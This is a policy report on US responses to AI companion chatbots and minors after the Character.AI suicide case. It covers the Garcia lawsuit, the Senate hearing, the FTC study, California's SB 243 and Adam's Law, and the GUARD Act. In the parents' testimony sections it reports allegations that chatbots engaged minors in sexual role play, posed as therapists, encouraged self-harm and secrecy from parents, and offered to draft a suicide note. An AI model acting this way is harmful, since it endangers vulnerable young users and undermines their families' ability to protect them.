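# US policy on AI companion chatbots and minors after the Character.AI suicide case

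## The Garcia case, the Senate hearing and the FTC inquiry

A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. On Character.AI, a platform run by the startup Character Technologies, users talk with AI "characters" that include fictional and celebrity personas and children's cartoon figures. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), other characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, exchanged messages with the platform's chatbots during the last months of his life and died by suicide in February 2024. His death became a reference point in a US policy debate about minors (people under 18). Some lawmakers want to impose duties on operators, the companies that make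 companion chatbots available, while others want to bar minors from using the products.

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, brought a wrongful-death suit in federal court in Florida in October 2024 against Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google had employed both men before they started the company and later rehired them (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Garcia alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, and that the defendants caused his death. No court ruled on these allegations. On January 7, 2026, the parties reported a "mediated settlement in principle" of all claims in a filing quoted by Dawn. The same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to CNN's Clare Duffy. The court then dismissed Garcia's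 case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). That window closed in April 2026. The parties did not disclose the terms, so neither the settlement amount nor any admission is public.

### The order of events

Between the filing of the suit and its settlement, California's legislature, the US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, all took up companion chatbots.

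| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies, its founders and Google |
| January 2025 | A California state senator introduces SB 243, a bill putting safety duties on operators |
| September 10–11, 2025 | The California legislature passes SB 243 |
| September 11, 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to report on their chatbots |
| September 16, 2025 | A Senate subcommittee hears Garcia and two other parents |
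| September 18, 2025 | The subcommittee's chair requests documents from five companies |
| October 28, 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act, a bill to bar minors from AI companions |
| January 7, 2026 | The parties report a settlement in Garcia's case |
| October 12, 2026 | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy |

California's legislature had finished with SB 243 and the FTC's commissioners had acted before the Senate hearing opened, so the testimony there cannot explain either action. Garcia's suit preceded everything else in the table, and SB 243 followed it by three months. That timing is equally consistent with the suit having prompted the bill and with the bill already having been in preparation.

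Other events in the same period could have moved senators and FTC commissioners to act even if they had never heard of Garcia. By April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* had published allegations about sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors. In August, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Meta after reports that its chatbots had held "romantic" exchanges with children. By the time of the hearing, the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, had sued OpenAI. The evidence for Garcia's influence is strongest for the GUARD Act, because Hawley chaired the hearing at which she asked for an age limit of 18 and six weeks later sponsored a bill to set one. But an expert witness made the same request at that hearing. The only direct testimony about her influence concerns litigation. A Texas mother told the senators that learning about Garcia had given her the courage to file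 her own suit.

### What the parents told the Senate

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism met on September 16, 2025. The committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), contains sworn testimony from three parents and one expert each from the advocacy group Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association. Two of the parents had lost a child. The third parent's son was alive and in residential treatment, so press accounts of three deaths are wrong.

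Garcia said chatbots on Character.AI had engaged her son in sexual role play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. She testified that when he confided suicidal thoughts, no reply told him that he was talking to a machine and needed help from a person, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. On his last night, he wrote to a chatbot about coming home to it, and the reply encouraged him. She blamed a design that gave the chatbots humanlike mannerisms, replies that mirror and validate a child's emotions, and a memory that builds a psychological profile. She also blamed the marketing of the app as safe for children 12 and older.

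Garcia also complained that she had not been able to read what her son wrote in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had read those messages, but she could not because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets. When asked which one change she most wanted, Garcia, who is a lawyer herself, called for testing before release, disclosure of the companies' own research, and age verification strict enough to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.

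Matthew Raine's son Adam died in April 2025 at 16. He had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, which his parents thought was a study tool. Raine said it began as a homework helper, became a confidant over about six months, and then became a "suicide coach." According to Raine, the chatbot discouraged Adam from leaving a sign that might have led his family to stop him, and offered to write a suicide note. Raine accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing on its GPT-4o model into one week to beat competitors to market.

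He asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. He called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said a chatbot should refuse to discuss self-harm or suicide with a minor. He had noticed that ChatGPT would shut down conversations on some politically sensitive topics, and concluded that OpenAI could make it do the same for self-harm and suicide. He also said he would not want ChatGPT to speak to a 20-year-old the way it spoke to his son, a concern that an age limit of 18 would not address.

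The third parent testified as Jane Doe, the name she uses in her suit against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her teenage son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it 12+. Within months, she said, he had panic attacks, withdrew from the family, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. She later found conversations on his phone in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, told him not to seek help from his parents, sent him sexual content and described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The family already had screen-time limits and parental controls, and the boy had no social media accounts.

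Doe said that when she sued, Character Technologies pushed the case into arbitration, a private alternative to court, by arguing that her son had accepted a contract at 15. She said that contract capped the company's liability at $100. By her account, the company then refused to take part in the arbitration and later compelled her son to give a deposition from a mental health institution, against the advice of his care team. Hawley described the $100 as an offer, and Doe agreed, but in her opening statement she described it as a cap that the company said would apply to any award. She asked Congress for safety testing and third-party certification before products are released, liability when they cause harm, and the right to bring such cases in open court.

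The parents asked for different things. Garcia wanted minors kept off the products. Doe's requests would let minors use a chatbot that had passed a test, and would allow lawsuits if it harmed them. Raine wanted the product changed for everyone, though when Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether chatbots should interact with young users at all, he wondered aloud whether the country needed AI companionship for the young.

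No company testified. Hawley said he had invited "representatives from the companies" and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone. He named no other invitee, and his office later confirmed that Zuckerberg had declined. On the morning of the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay on teen safety, which Hawley held up and dismissed as a promise to do better. Senator Marsha Blackburn read out a comment from an unnamed Meta spokesman, who had responded to press reports from the spring by calling the sexual conversations they described so "manufactured" as to be hypothetical.

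Two days later, Hawley wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, asking for all communications related to their chatbot policies by October 17, 2025. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) presents the letters as an expansion of the Meta inquiry. Its introduction refers to "several parents who lost their children to suicide," imprecise wording that may have contributed to the wrong count. The letter says only that three parents testified about harms to their children. The requests did not have the force of a subpoena, which Blackburn had raised at the hearing as a possible next step.

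### What the testimony can establish

The parents' evidence is strong on what the chatbots wrote. They or their lawyers had the chats, and Hawley displayed some of Doe's screenshots at the hearing. Unless someone shows that the logs are false, they prove that these products sent these messages to a minor, including messages telling him to hide his injuries from his parents.

The testimony is also good evidence that a chatbot's role can be hard for parents to see. All three parents noticed a change in their child, but none connected it to a chatbot at the time. Garcia's son gave up hiking and fishing and his grades fell, Doe's son stayed in his room, and Raine thought for a month or more that Adam was angry with him. Doe said that a psychologist she consulted had trouble taking seriously the idea that a chatbot was involved. Klobuchar mentioned a girl who died in 2023 and whose parents learned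 of her Character.AI conversations only in 2025. Doe's family had already set up parental controls, so her account weakens the argument that watchful parents are enough protection, at least with the tools then available.

Even genuine excerpts have limits, though, because a family or a lawyer selects them from months of messages. Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count does not separate messages that encouraged him from messages that referred him to a crisis line, and Klobuchar, citing Raine's written testimony, said that ChatGPT had referred him to one a number of times. She concluded that the system had detected that he was at risk and the conversation had continued anyway, which may be the more damaging point.

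Causation is harder to establish. Doe compared dates and found that her son's first injuries coincided with the chat in which a character introduced the idea. That is better evidence than a general impression of decline, and a jury might find it persuasive. But distress may lead a teenager to spend more time with a chatbot and to steer the conversation toward that distress. JURIST describes Setzer as having struggled with his mental health. If the chatbot caused a death, the death would not have happened without it, and nobody can tell from one child's logs what that child would have done otherwise. Raine believes that a different answer at one moment would have saved his son, and he may be right, but nobody can check.

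The three families at the hearing were there because something had gone terribly wrong, so their cases cannot show how common the harm is. Counting lawsuits does not help much either. By June 2026 there were at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies over chatbots, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), while Character.AI alone had more than two million accounts belonging to minors in the United States, according to The News International (2026). Dividing the first number by the second would give a meaningless rate, because some families never find the chats, many harms fall short of death, and a complaint is an allegation. A usable estimate would need to start from the operators' records of how many minors use the product, how often conversations turn to self-harm, and what the system does next.

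### The FTC's study

The FTC can demand records of that kind. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act authorizes it to conduct wide-ranging studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose," in the words of the FTC's announcement. The agency can order a company to file what the statute calls a special report, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking any law.

On September 10, 2025, the FTC commissioners adopted a resolution directing staff to use compulsory process on companies that offer "generative AI companion products or services." The next day the FTC announced orders to seven companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The vote was 3–0. The FTC had only three commissioners at the time because President Trump had removed the two Democratic members earlier that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens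 Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Two of the three, Melissa Holyoak and Mark Meador, issued separate statements. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a concern from those statements that companies' employees might have warned of inadequate safety work before the products were released.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the template for the demand, set a deadline of 45 days, which would have fallen in late October. Companies had to explain how they develop and approve characters, generate replies from user input, and test for harm before and after release. They had to describe what they do to reduce harm to children, what they tell users and parents about the risks, and how they enforce their age limits. They also had to report what they do with personal information from conversations and how they make money from engagement, with revenue broken down by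 age group. The revenue breakdown bears directly on a charge the senators repeatedly made without figures, that operators profit from holding a child's attention.

On November 10, 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to receive the companies' answers to its inquiry (Hughes, 2025, *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*). In June 2026 he told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year" (2027). He said such studies usually take about five years and that the FTC had kept the list of companies short to go faster. He hoped the findings would be useful to Congress and state legislators.

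A 6(b) study ends in a report. To fine a company, order a change to a product or compensate a family, the FTC would have to open a case and prove a violation. Ferguson has said the agency should first learn how chatbots work, then work out what consumers expect of them, and only then bring cases under its existing authority over deception, unfairness and false advertising. Consumer expectations matter because a deception case depends on whether a company's claim misled people. If an operator calls an app safe for 12-year-olds, for instance, the FTC would want to know what parents understand that to mean and what the operator's own tests had found. Ferguson said that he did not want "to learn about the market through enforcement." He added that he respected Florida's attorney general, who had just sued OpenAI and Altman, but he did not plan to do the same.

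This approach is defensible for an agency that has to win in court, but it is slow. By early December 2026, nearly fifteen months after the orders, the FTC had published no report from the study and announced no enforcement action arising from it. In October 2026, as part of a separate inquiry begun that summer, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Unlike the 6(b) orders, those subpoenas are a step toward possible enforcement. But they reportedly seek documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and Anthropic was never part of the companion chatbot study.

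Ferguson also told MLex that the last thing he wanted was a report on an industry that had changed shape since the study began. Character Technologies, one of the seven recipients, has already filed for Chapter 11 protection, in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), but did not say how much each contributed. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Because the settlement sums are secret, outsiders cannot tell how far Garcia's case and the others contributed to its financial trouble.

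Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction with an offer of $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration, for the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts and chat data. Forty state attorneys general had asked the bankruptcy court in October to protect children and consumers in any sale, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office says. A coalition of 42 has since objected to the transfer, according to The News International, arguing that the buyer must keep Character.AI's original privacy promises and that minors' conversations need protection from resale. The judge has set the sale hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026.

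## California's duties on chatbot operators: SB 243 and Adam's Law

California let minors keep using companion chatbots and put duties on operators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. On September 10, 2026, he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which replaces SB 243's rules for users known to be minors with much longer ones. Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced both bills.

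### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can give humanlike responses and meet a user's social needs, however the operator markets it. The staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) counts ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible companion chatbots, which matters because Raine's son used ChatGPT.

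The law exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical help. It also exempts video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to draw an emotional response. A homework helper that students also confide in would not qualify for the productivity exemption, because they do not use it only for productivity.

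Some duties apply whatever the user's age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also maintain a crisis protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users who express thoughts of either to a hotline or text line, and may not let the chatbot engage with users without one. It must publish the protocol's details on its website and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

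An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take "reasonable measures" against some sexual content. The sexual-content duty covers only visual material and statements that directly tell the minor to engage in sexual conduct, so much of the written role play that Garcia described to the Senate would fall outside it.

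These extra duties apply only when an operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor, and SB 243 doesn't require operators to find out. A 13-year-old who enters a false birth year is treated as an adult. An operator that never asks about age will know of few minors among its users, and asking can only add to its duties. In 2026 Padilla tried to tighten the rules with another bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). Its official digest described a "constructive knowledge" standard, which would have covered operators that should have known a user's age, but the bill's operative text still used "actual knowledge." The Assembly moved the bill to the inactive file on August 30.

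From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data. The referral counts will show how often a system detected a risk, but not what users did next or how many cases it missed.

SB 243 relies on a private right of action, which California's 2018 bot disclosure law lacked, according to the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026). A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. SB 243 contains no fine that a state agency could impose.

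Assembly amendments narrowed the bill's duties, exempted certain products, removed a requirement for third-party audits and delayed the start date, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). The trade group TechNet later wrote that legislators dropped the audits after companies showed them the compliance burden and the risk to proprietary information. The Senate accepted the amended bill by 33 votes to 3.

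### The vetoed bill and the ballot measure

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored. It would have barred operators from offering a minor any companion chatbot that could foreseeably do certain things, such as encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit exchanges with the minor. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Newsom called such exchanges "abhorrent" but warned that the restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. He argued that adolescents must learn to use AI safely and cannot do so if the law keeps them away from it.

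His reading of the bill is plausible. No developer can show that a language model will never produce a given kind of reply, and after the reported cases it is hard to call such replies unforeseeable, so a cautious operator would have shut minors out. But the Senate had already narrowed the bill to "the most egregiously harmful behaviors," in the words of the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and supporters could argue that a company that cannot rule those out should not offer the product to children.

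Common Sense Media then teamed up with OpenAI, which the Raines were suing, on a ballot measure to amend SB 243, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It would have required operators to offer parents alerts when a child expressed an intent to self-harm, publish their safety policies and undergo independent audits. The state attorney general would have enforced the rules. A coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups criticized the measure's contents and objected to OpenAI writing its own regulations. The advocacy group Children Now found "numerous loopholes." The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) shows that business groups also wanted the issue back in the Legislature. The sponsors halted the campaign.

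SB 1119 kept much of the initiative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill sought to build on the initiative's framework, which already combined age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age) with risk assessments, content restrictions, audits and enforcement. California's Senate Judiciary Committee instead traced the bill to meetings with interested groups after the veto, though both accounts can be true. OpenAI supported the final law, and the Senate's last vote on it was 39–0.

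### How Adam's Law works

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), closes most of the actual-knowledge gap. An operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections the law grants a "child," its word for a minor.

On phones, operators will mostly determine a user's age from a signal sent by the operating system. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. An operator that receives this signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age bracket (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Where no signal establishes the user's age, for example in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard of the state's 2024 social media law. Draft regulations under that law would accept facial age estimation, government identification and certain cryptographic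 proofs, but not a user's own statement.

An operator that keeps minors out has to do little more than check ages and publicly describe how the check works. Excluding minors is therefore an easy way to comply, even though Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid their exclusion. Character.AI had already announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators that admit minors must assess its risks of physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. They must also explain their methods and take reasonable steps against the risks they find. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify that choice.

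The chatbot's default settings limit a minor to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. They also turn off push notifications and persistent memory, which is the use of earlier conversations in later ones, except for information needed for purposes such as safety. An operator can leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective guardrails, such as ones that keep the chatbot from returning to topics the operator has identified as risky. Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults, and that parent can also block a child under 16 altogether.

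Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of 14 listed things with a minor. These include expressing or simulating romantic interest, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and using flattery out of proportion to the context. Others closely match the parents' testimony, such as encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from taking a safety concern to an adult, and telling a child to conceal use of the chatbot.

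Press accounts have overstated what the law requires operators to tell parents. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text gives operators a choice. If they determine that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, they must do at least one of the following:

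- notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the notice would not itself risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child about it
- give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent

An operator can therefore choose the crisis line every time. It is required to notify a parent, where practicable, only if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The June 2026 draft would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk.

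After such an event, or after notifying a parent of a threat, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Adam's Law would preserve messages like the ones Garcia was not allowed to read, but it would give parents no right to see them beyond what California's privacy law already allows.

Existing operators must get an independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. They must post a summary of each audit, but the full report stays confidential. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A company like Character Technologies would almost certainly be exempt from the early audits, judging by the auction price of its business.

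Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue over violations of most of the product rules. To qualify, emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law sets no minimum award.

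### A six-month gap in 2027

Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties to known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement duties do not start until July 1. For those six months, neither law will require operators to tell known minors that a chatbot is AI (unless a reasonable person would be misled), send them break reminders or restrict sexual content. The crisis protocol requirement remains in force, as do obligations under other laws.

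The new age signals also begin on January 1, according to CalMatters (2026), so operators will start to learn which users are minors on the same day that SB 243's duties toward those users end.

This looks like a drafting mistake. TechNet had complained that SB 243's three-hour reminders and the new bill's periodic notices overlapped but set different standards, and committee staff suggested aligning the laws. Deleting the old duties removed the overlap but created another problem.

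The duty to determine age has no delayed date, so it also starts in January. From then on, an operator that cannot determine age must treat everyone as a child, but the sections that list a child's protections do not become operative until July. The more natural reading is that the operator has no protections to apply before July, though a lawyer could argue that it must apply them early.

### One conversation under each law

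Suppose a 15-year-old in California chats with a companion chatbot for four hours without a break and mentions suicide.

| Period | Operator knows the user is 15 | Operator does not know the user's age |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, through December 31, 2026 | AI disclosure, a break reminder by the third hour, and a crisis referral | Crisis referral; AI notice only if a reasonable person would be misled |
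| January 1 to June 30, 2027 | Crisis referral; AI notice only if a reasonable person would be misled | The same |
| Adam's Law, from July 1, 2027 | Session ends after one hour by default; usage reminders, AI notices and a crisis referral; for a credible and imminent threat, notice to a linked parent or a direct crisis-line connection | The same, because the operator must treat the user as a child |

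SB 243 allows a chatbot to continue the conversation after a crisis referral, as reportedly happened in Adam Raine's case, so a referral alone may not change much. The law also requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing self-harm content, but this is a weaker duty than producing a safe reply.

Under Adam's Law, the four-hour session should not happen unless a parent has lifted the limits. The teenager could still spend two hours with one operator's chatbot and two with another's, because the daily cap applies to each operator separately. A mention of suicide calls for a referral, and a stronger response is required only if the operator judges the threat credible and imminent. If the teenager has no linked parent account, the only stronger response available is to connect them to a crisis line. The time limit has no exception for a child in crisis, so operators will have to decide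 how to end a session when a user has just disclosed suicidal thoughts.

Age signals can still be wrong. If a 15-year-old uses a device set up for an adult, the operator may receive a signal that the user is an adult and apply only SB 243's general rules.

### Arguments over the duties

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected that the cost of annual risk assessments and audits would fall disproportionately on small companies. The final law ties assessments to new releases and major changes, lets one assessment cover comparable chatbots, and exempts most startups from audits until 2032. These concessions are substantial, but a small company's companion app can be popular and no safer than a large company's.

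TechNet argued that legislators should first find out whether SB 243 works. It had a point about timing, since the first reports under that law are not due until July 2027. But waiting for those reports would not have settled the question, because their referral counts and protocol descriptions will be too little to show whether the law has prevented harm.

The complaint about prescriptive design is stronger. TechNet said the one-hour and two-hour limits make little sense for a 17-year-old doing schoolwork with a general assistant, and the law's definition is broad enough that this could realistically happen. Parents can lift the limits, but they stay in place for a teenager whose parents never link an account. The law exempts chatbots that colleges provide solely for education but has no equivalent exemption for high schools. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy defended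 strict defaults by arguing that parents cannot keep up with every new control, and Jane Doe's testimony supports that argument.

TechNet warned that private suits could lead to duplicative and abusive litigation under two laws. Legislators removed punitive damages from the final version and barred private claims under the state's general unfair-competition statute. Families' remaining right to sue may be less useful than it looks, because neither California law forbids the kind of arbitration clause that Doe described.

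Other critics found the bill too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute was listed as an opponent in April, but by July it had offered to support the bill if it included parts of a New York bill that drew on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on simulated affection and friendship. The final law bans simulated romance and claims of a special relationship, but a chatbot can still act as a friend. Oakland Privacy asked the Legislature to protect users of all ages, which would have addressed Raine's concern about how ChatGPT would speak to a 20-year-old.

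Limits on what a chatbot may say also raise a First Amendment question. The Assembly committee's staff argued that the state can restrict AI output when no human is choosing the words. They cited a May 2025 ruling in Garcia's lawsuit, in which the Florida judge rejected Character Technologies' free-speech defense and let the case proceed on a products-liability theory. The ruling gives the staff's argument some support, but the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

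Litigation over another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Act, gives a closer indication of the risk. Courts have blocked parts of that law on free-speech and vagueness grounds, although in 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the broader claim that the whole act was an unlawful restriction on content. Judging by those rulings, the ban on flattery "disproportionate to the context" is probably the part of Adam's Law most vulnerable to challenge, while the one-hour limit is much less vulnerable. A severability clause would let the rest of the law stand if a court struck down one provision.

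## The GUARD Act: a federal ban on AI companions for minors

The GUARD Act (S. 3062), which Senator Hawley introduced on October 28, 2025, would require operators to verify users' ages and keep anyone under 18 from using what it calls an "AI companion," even if a parent consents. California, by contrast, lets minors keep using companion chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version of the bill on April 30, 2026. As of early December 2026, the bill was not law, and no full Senate vote had been reported.

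### What the committee changed

The committee replaced the whole text with Hawley's own substitute, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The official print, the *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), contains both versions.

| Subject | Introduced, October 2025 | Approved in committee, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and age verification | Users of almost any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
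| Minors' access to AI companions | Prohibited | Prohibited, under a new definition |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Notice that it provides no professional services | At the start and at regular intervals | The same |
| Crime concerning sexual content | Making or offering a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct, or erotically describes or simulates it to them |
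| Crime concerning self-harm and violence | Making or offering a chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit such acts or homicide |
| Maximum criminal fine or civil penalty | $100,000 each | $250,000 each |

The change in the first row matters most to ordinary users. Under the bill as introduced, adults would have needed an account and proof of age even to have a general assistant draft a letter. The committee limited those requirements to AI companions. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. Operators would then have to freeze every existing AI companion account until its user proved they were an adult, and new users would have to prove it when they signed up.

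Under the amended bill, operators could verify age with government identification, or with age information from a bank, operating system or app store that had checked such identification. They could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method, but a typed birth date would not be enough. Users would have to be re-verified periodically, at intervals the bill does not specify. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* overstated this requirement, reporting that users would have to produce identification, biometrics or financial data every time they talked to an AI companion.

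The disclosure duties still cover chatbots in general and users of every age. A chatbot could not claim to be human or present itself as a licensed therapist, physician or lawyer. The rule on professionals addresses Garcia's complaint about chatbots that posed as psychotherapists. SB 243 has weaker disclosure requirements because it does not require an AI notice for every user.

A company would commit either of the new crimes only if it knew what its chatbot was doing or showed "reckless disregard" for it, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Recklessness is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that triggers SB 243's duties to minors, because a company could not protect itself simply by choosing not to investigate. The penalty would be a fine, with no prison term.

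The committee raised the fines but made both crimes harder to prove. Showing that a chatbot "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexual conduct would no longer be enough to convict. Showing that it encourages suicide would not be enough either, unless the encouragement amounts to soliciting, inducing or coercing. A defense lawyer could argue, for example, that the message telling Jane Doe's son that killing his parents would be understandable fell short of inducing him to do it. The committee also limited the self-harm offense to cases involving minors. The introduced version had no age limit, so it would have also covered young adults, whom Matthew Raine was worried about too.

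The US Attorney General could sue for a court order, civil penalties and restitution over violations of the age-verification, disclosure and access rules. State attorneys general could seek only court orders. The committee removed the US Attorney General's power to issue subpoenas under the act and barred regulations that add requirements the act does not expressly authorize. Neither version gives families a right to sue under the act.

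Neither version requires a crisis protocol or pre-release safety testing. If a teenager got past the age check, or used a chatbot that didn't meet the definition of an AI companion, the act's only protections would be its disclosures and the threat of prosecution.

### Which chatbots count as AI companions

The introduced bill covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Under the amended definition, a chatbot must behave in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. It must also do at least one of the following:

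- persistently respond in ways that suggest affection or attachment toward the user, or engage in interactions that involve the user's emotional disclosures
- present a persistent identity, persona or character and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity"

The definition now depends on how a chatbot behaves rather than on what its maker designed it for. An operator could not avoid the definition by marketing a confidant chatbot as a productivity tool. But a product built for other purposes could meet it because of what users choose to tell the chatbot.

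A Character.AI persona is easy to classify as an AI companion. It is openly a fictional character and keeps one identity across conversations, and a persona that acts as a girlfriend or best friend clearly simulates a relationship.

ChatGPT is much harder to classify. Answering factual questions would not make it an AI companion, but Adam Raine's later conversations with it, as his father described them, involved emotional disclosures and looked much like a sustained relationship. The bill's wording is also ambiguous, because "sustained" may apply only to the relationship and not to the "emotional interaction." If so, a single sympathetic exchange about a breakup might be enough to meet the definition.

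The consequences for OpenAI would be large either way, because the bill classifies whole chatbots rather than individual conversations. If ChatGPT is an AI companion, every user must prove they are an adult, and no minor may use it, even for help with algebra. OpenAI could try to avoid that by offering minors a separate version that redirects emotional conversations. The bill doesn't specify whether such a version would count as a different chatbot.

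A homework tutor that encourages its pupil would probably fall outside the definition, because praising a child for solving a hard problem does not express attachment to her. A tutor that can discuss only mathematics may not be a "chatbot" under the bill, which excludes software that gives only contextualized replies and cannot respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. The definition is more likely to cover a tutor that is a named cartoon character, remembers the pupil, asks about her day and says it missed her.

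The bill does not cover video-game characters with prewritten dialogue, because it applies only to responses that are "not fully predetermined." A character that generates its own lines but can talk only about the game would likely qualify for the narrow-purpose exclusion. The result would be much the same as under SB 243, which expressly exempts such characters. A character that will discuss anything and behaves as the player's loyal friend would be an AI companion, even in a game rated for children.

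### Complaints about scope and exemptions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, campaigned against the bill as introduced. EFF's *Tell Congress*, an appeal to supporters shortly before the committee vote, warned that the bill could require age checks on almost any public chatbot, even one that only handles customer service or helps with searches. This was a fair reading of the age-verification rule but a less fair description of the ban, which applied only to AI companions. Still, the original definition of an AI companion was loose enough that a cautious operator might have kept minors off a general assistant too.

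EFF later acknowledged that the amendment addressed some of its broadest concerns, but still objected on grounds of privacy, online speech and parental choice. Some of that breadth remains in the disclosure rules. For example, a store's chatbot may not qualify for the narrow-purpose exclusion if it runs on a general model and will also answer a history question. It would then have to tell shoppers at regular intervals that it does not provide psychological services.

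EFF also predicted, in a blog post quoted by The Record, that companies facing legal uncertainty and serious liability "won't parse small distinctions" and would block minors entirely. The committee's narrower definition reduces that uncertainty, but the maximum penalty is two and a half times as large, which gives operators more reason to be cautious about any uncertainty that remains.

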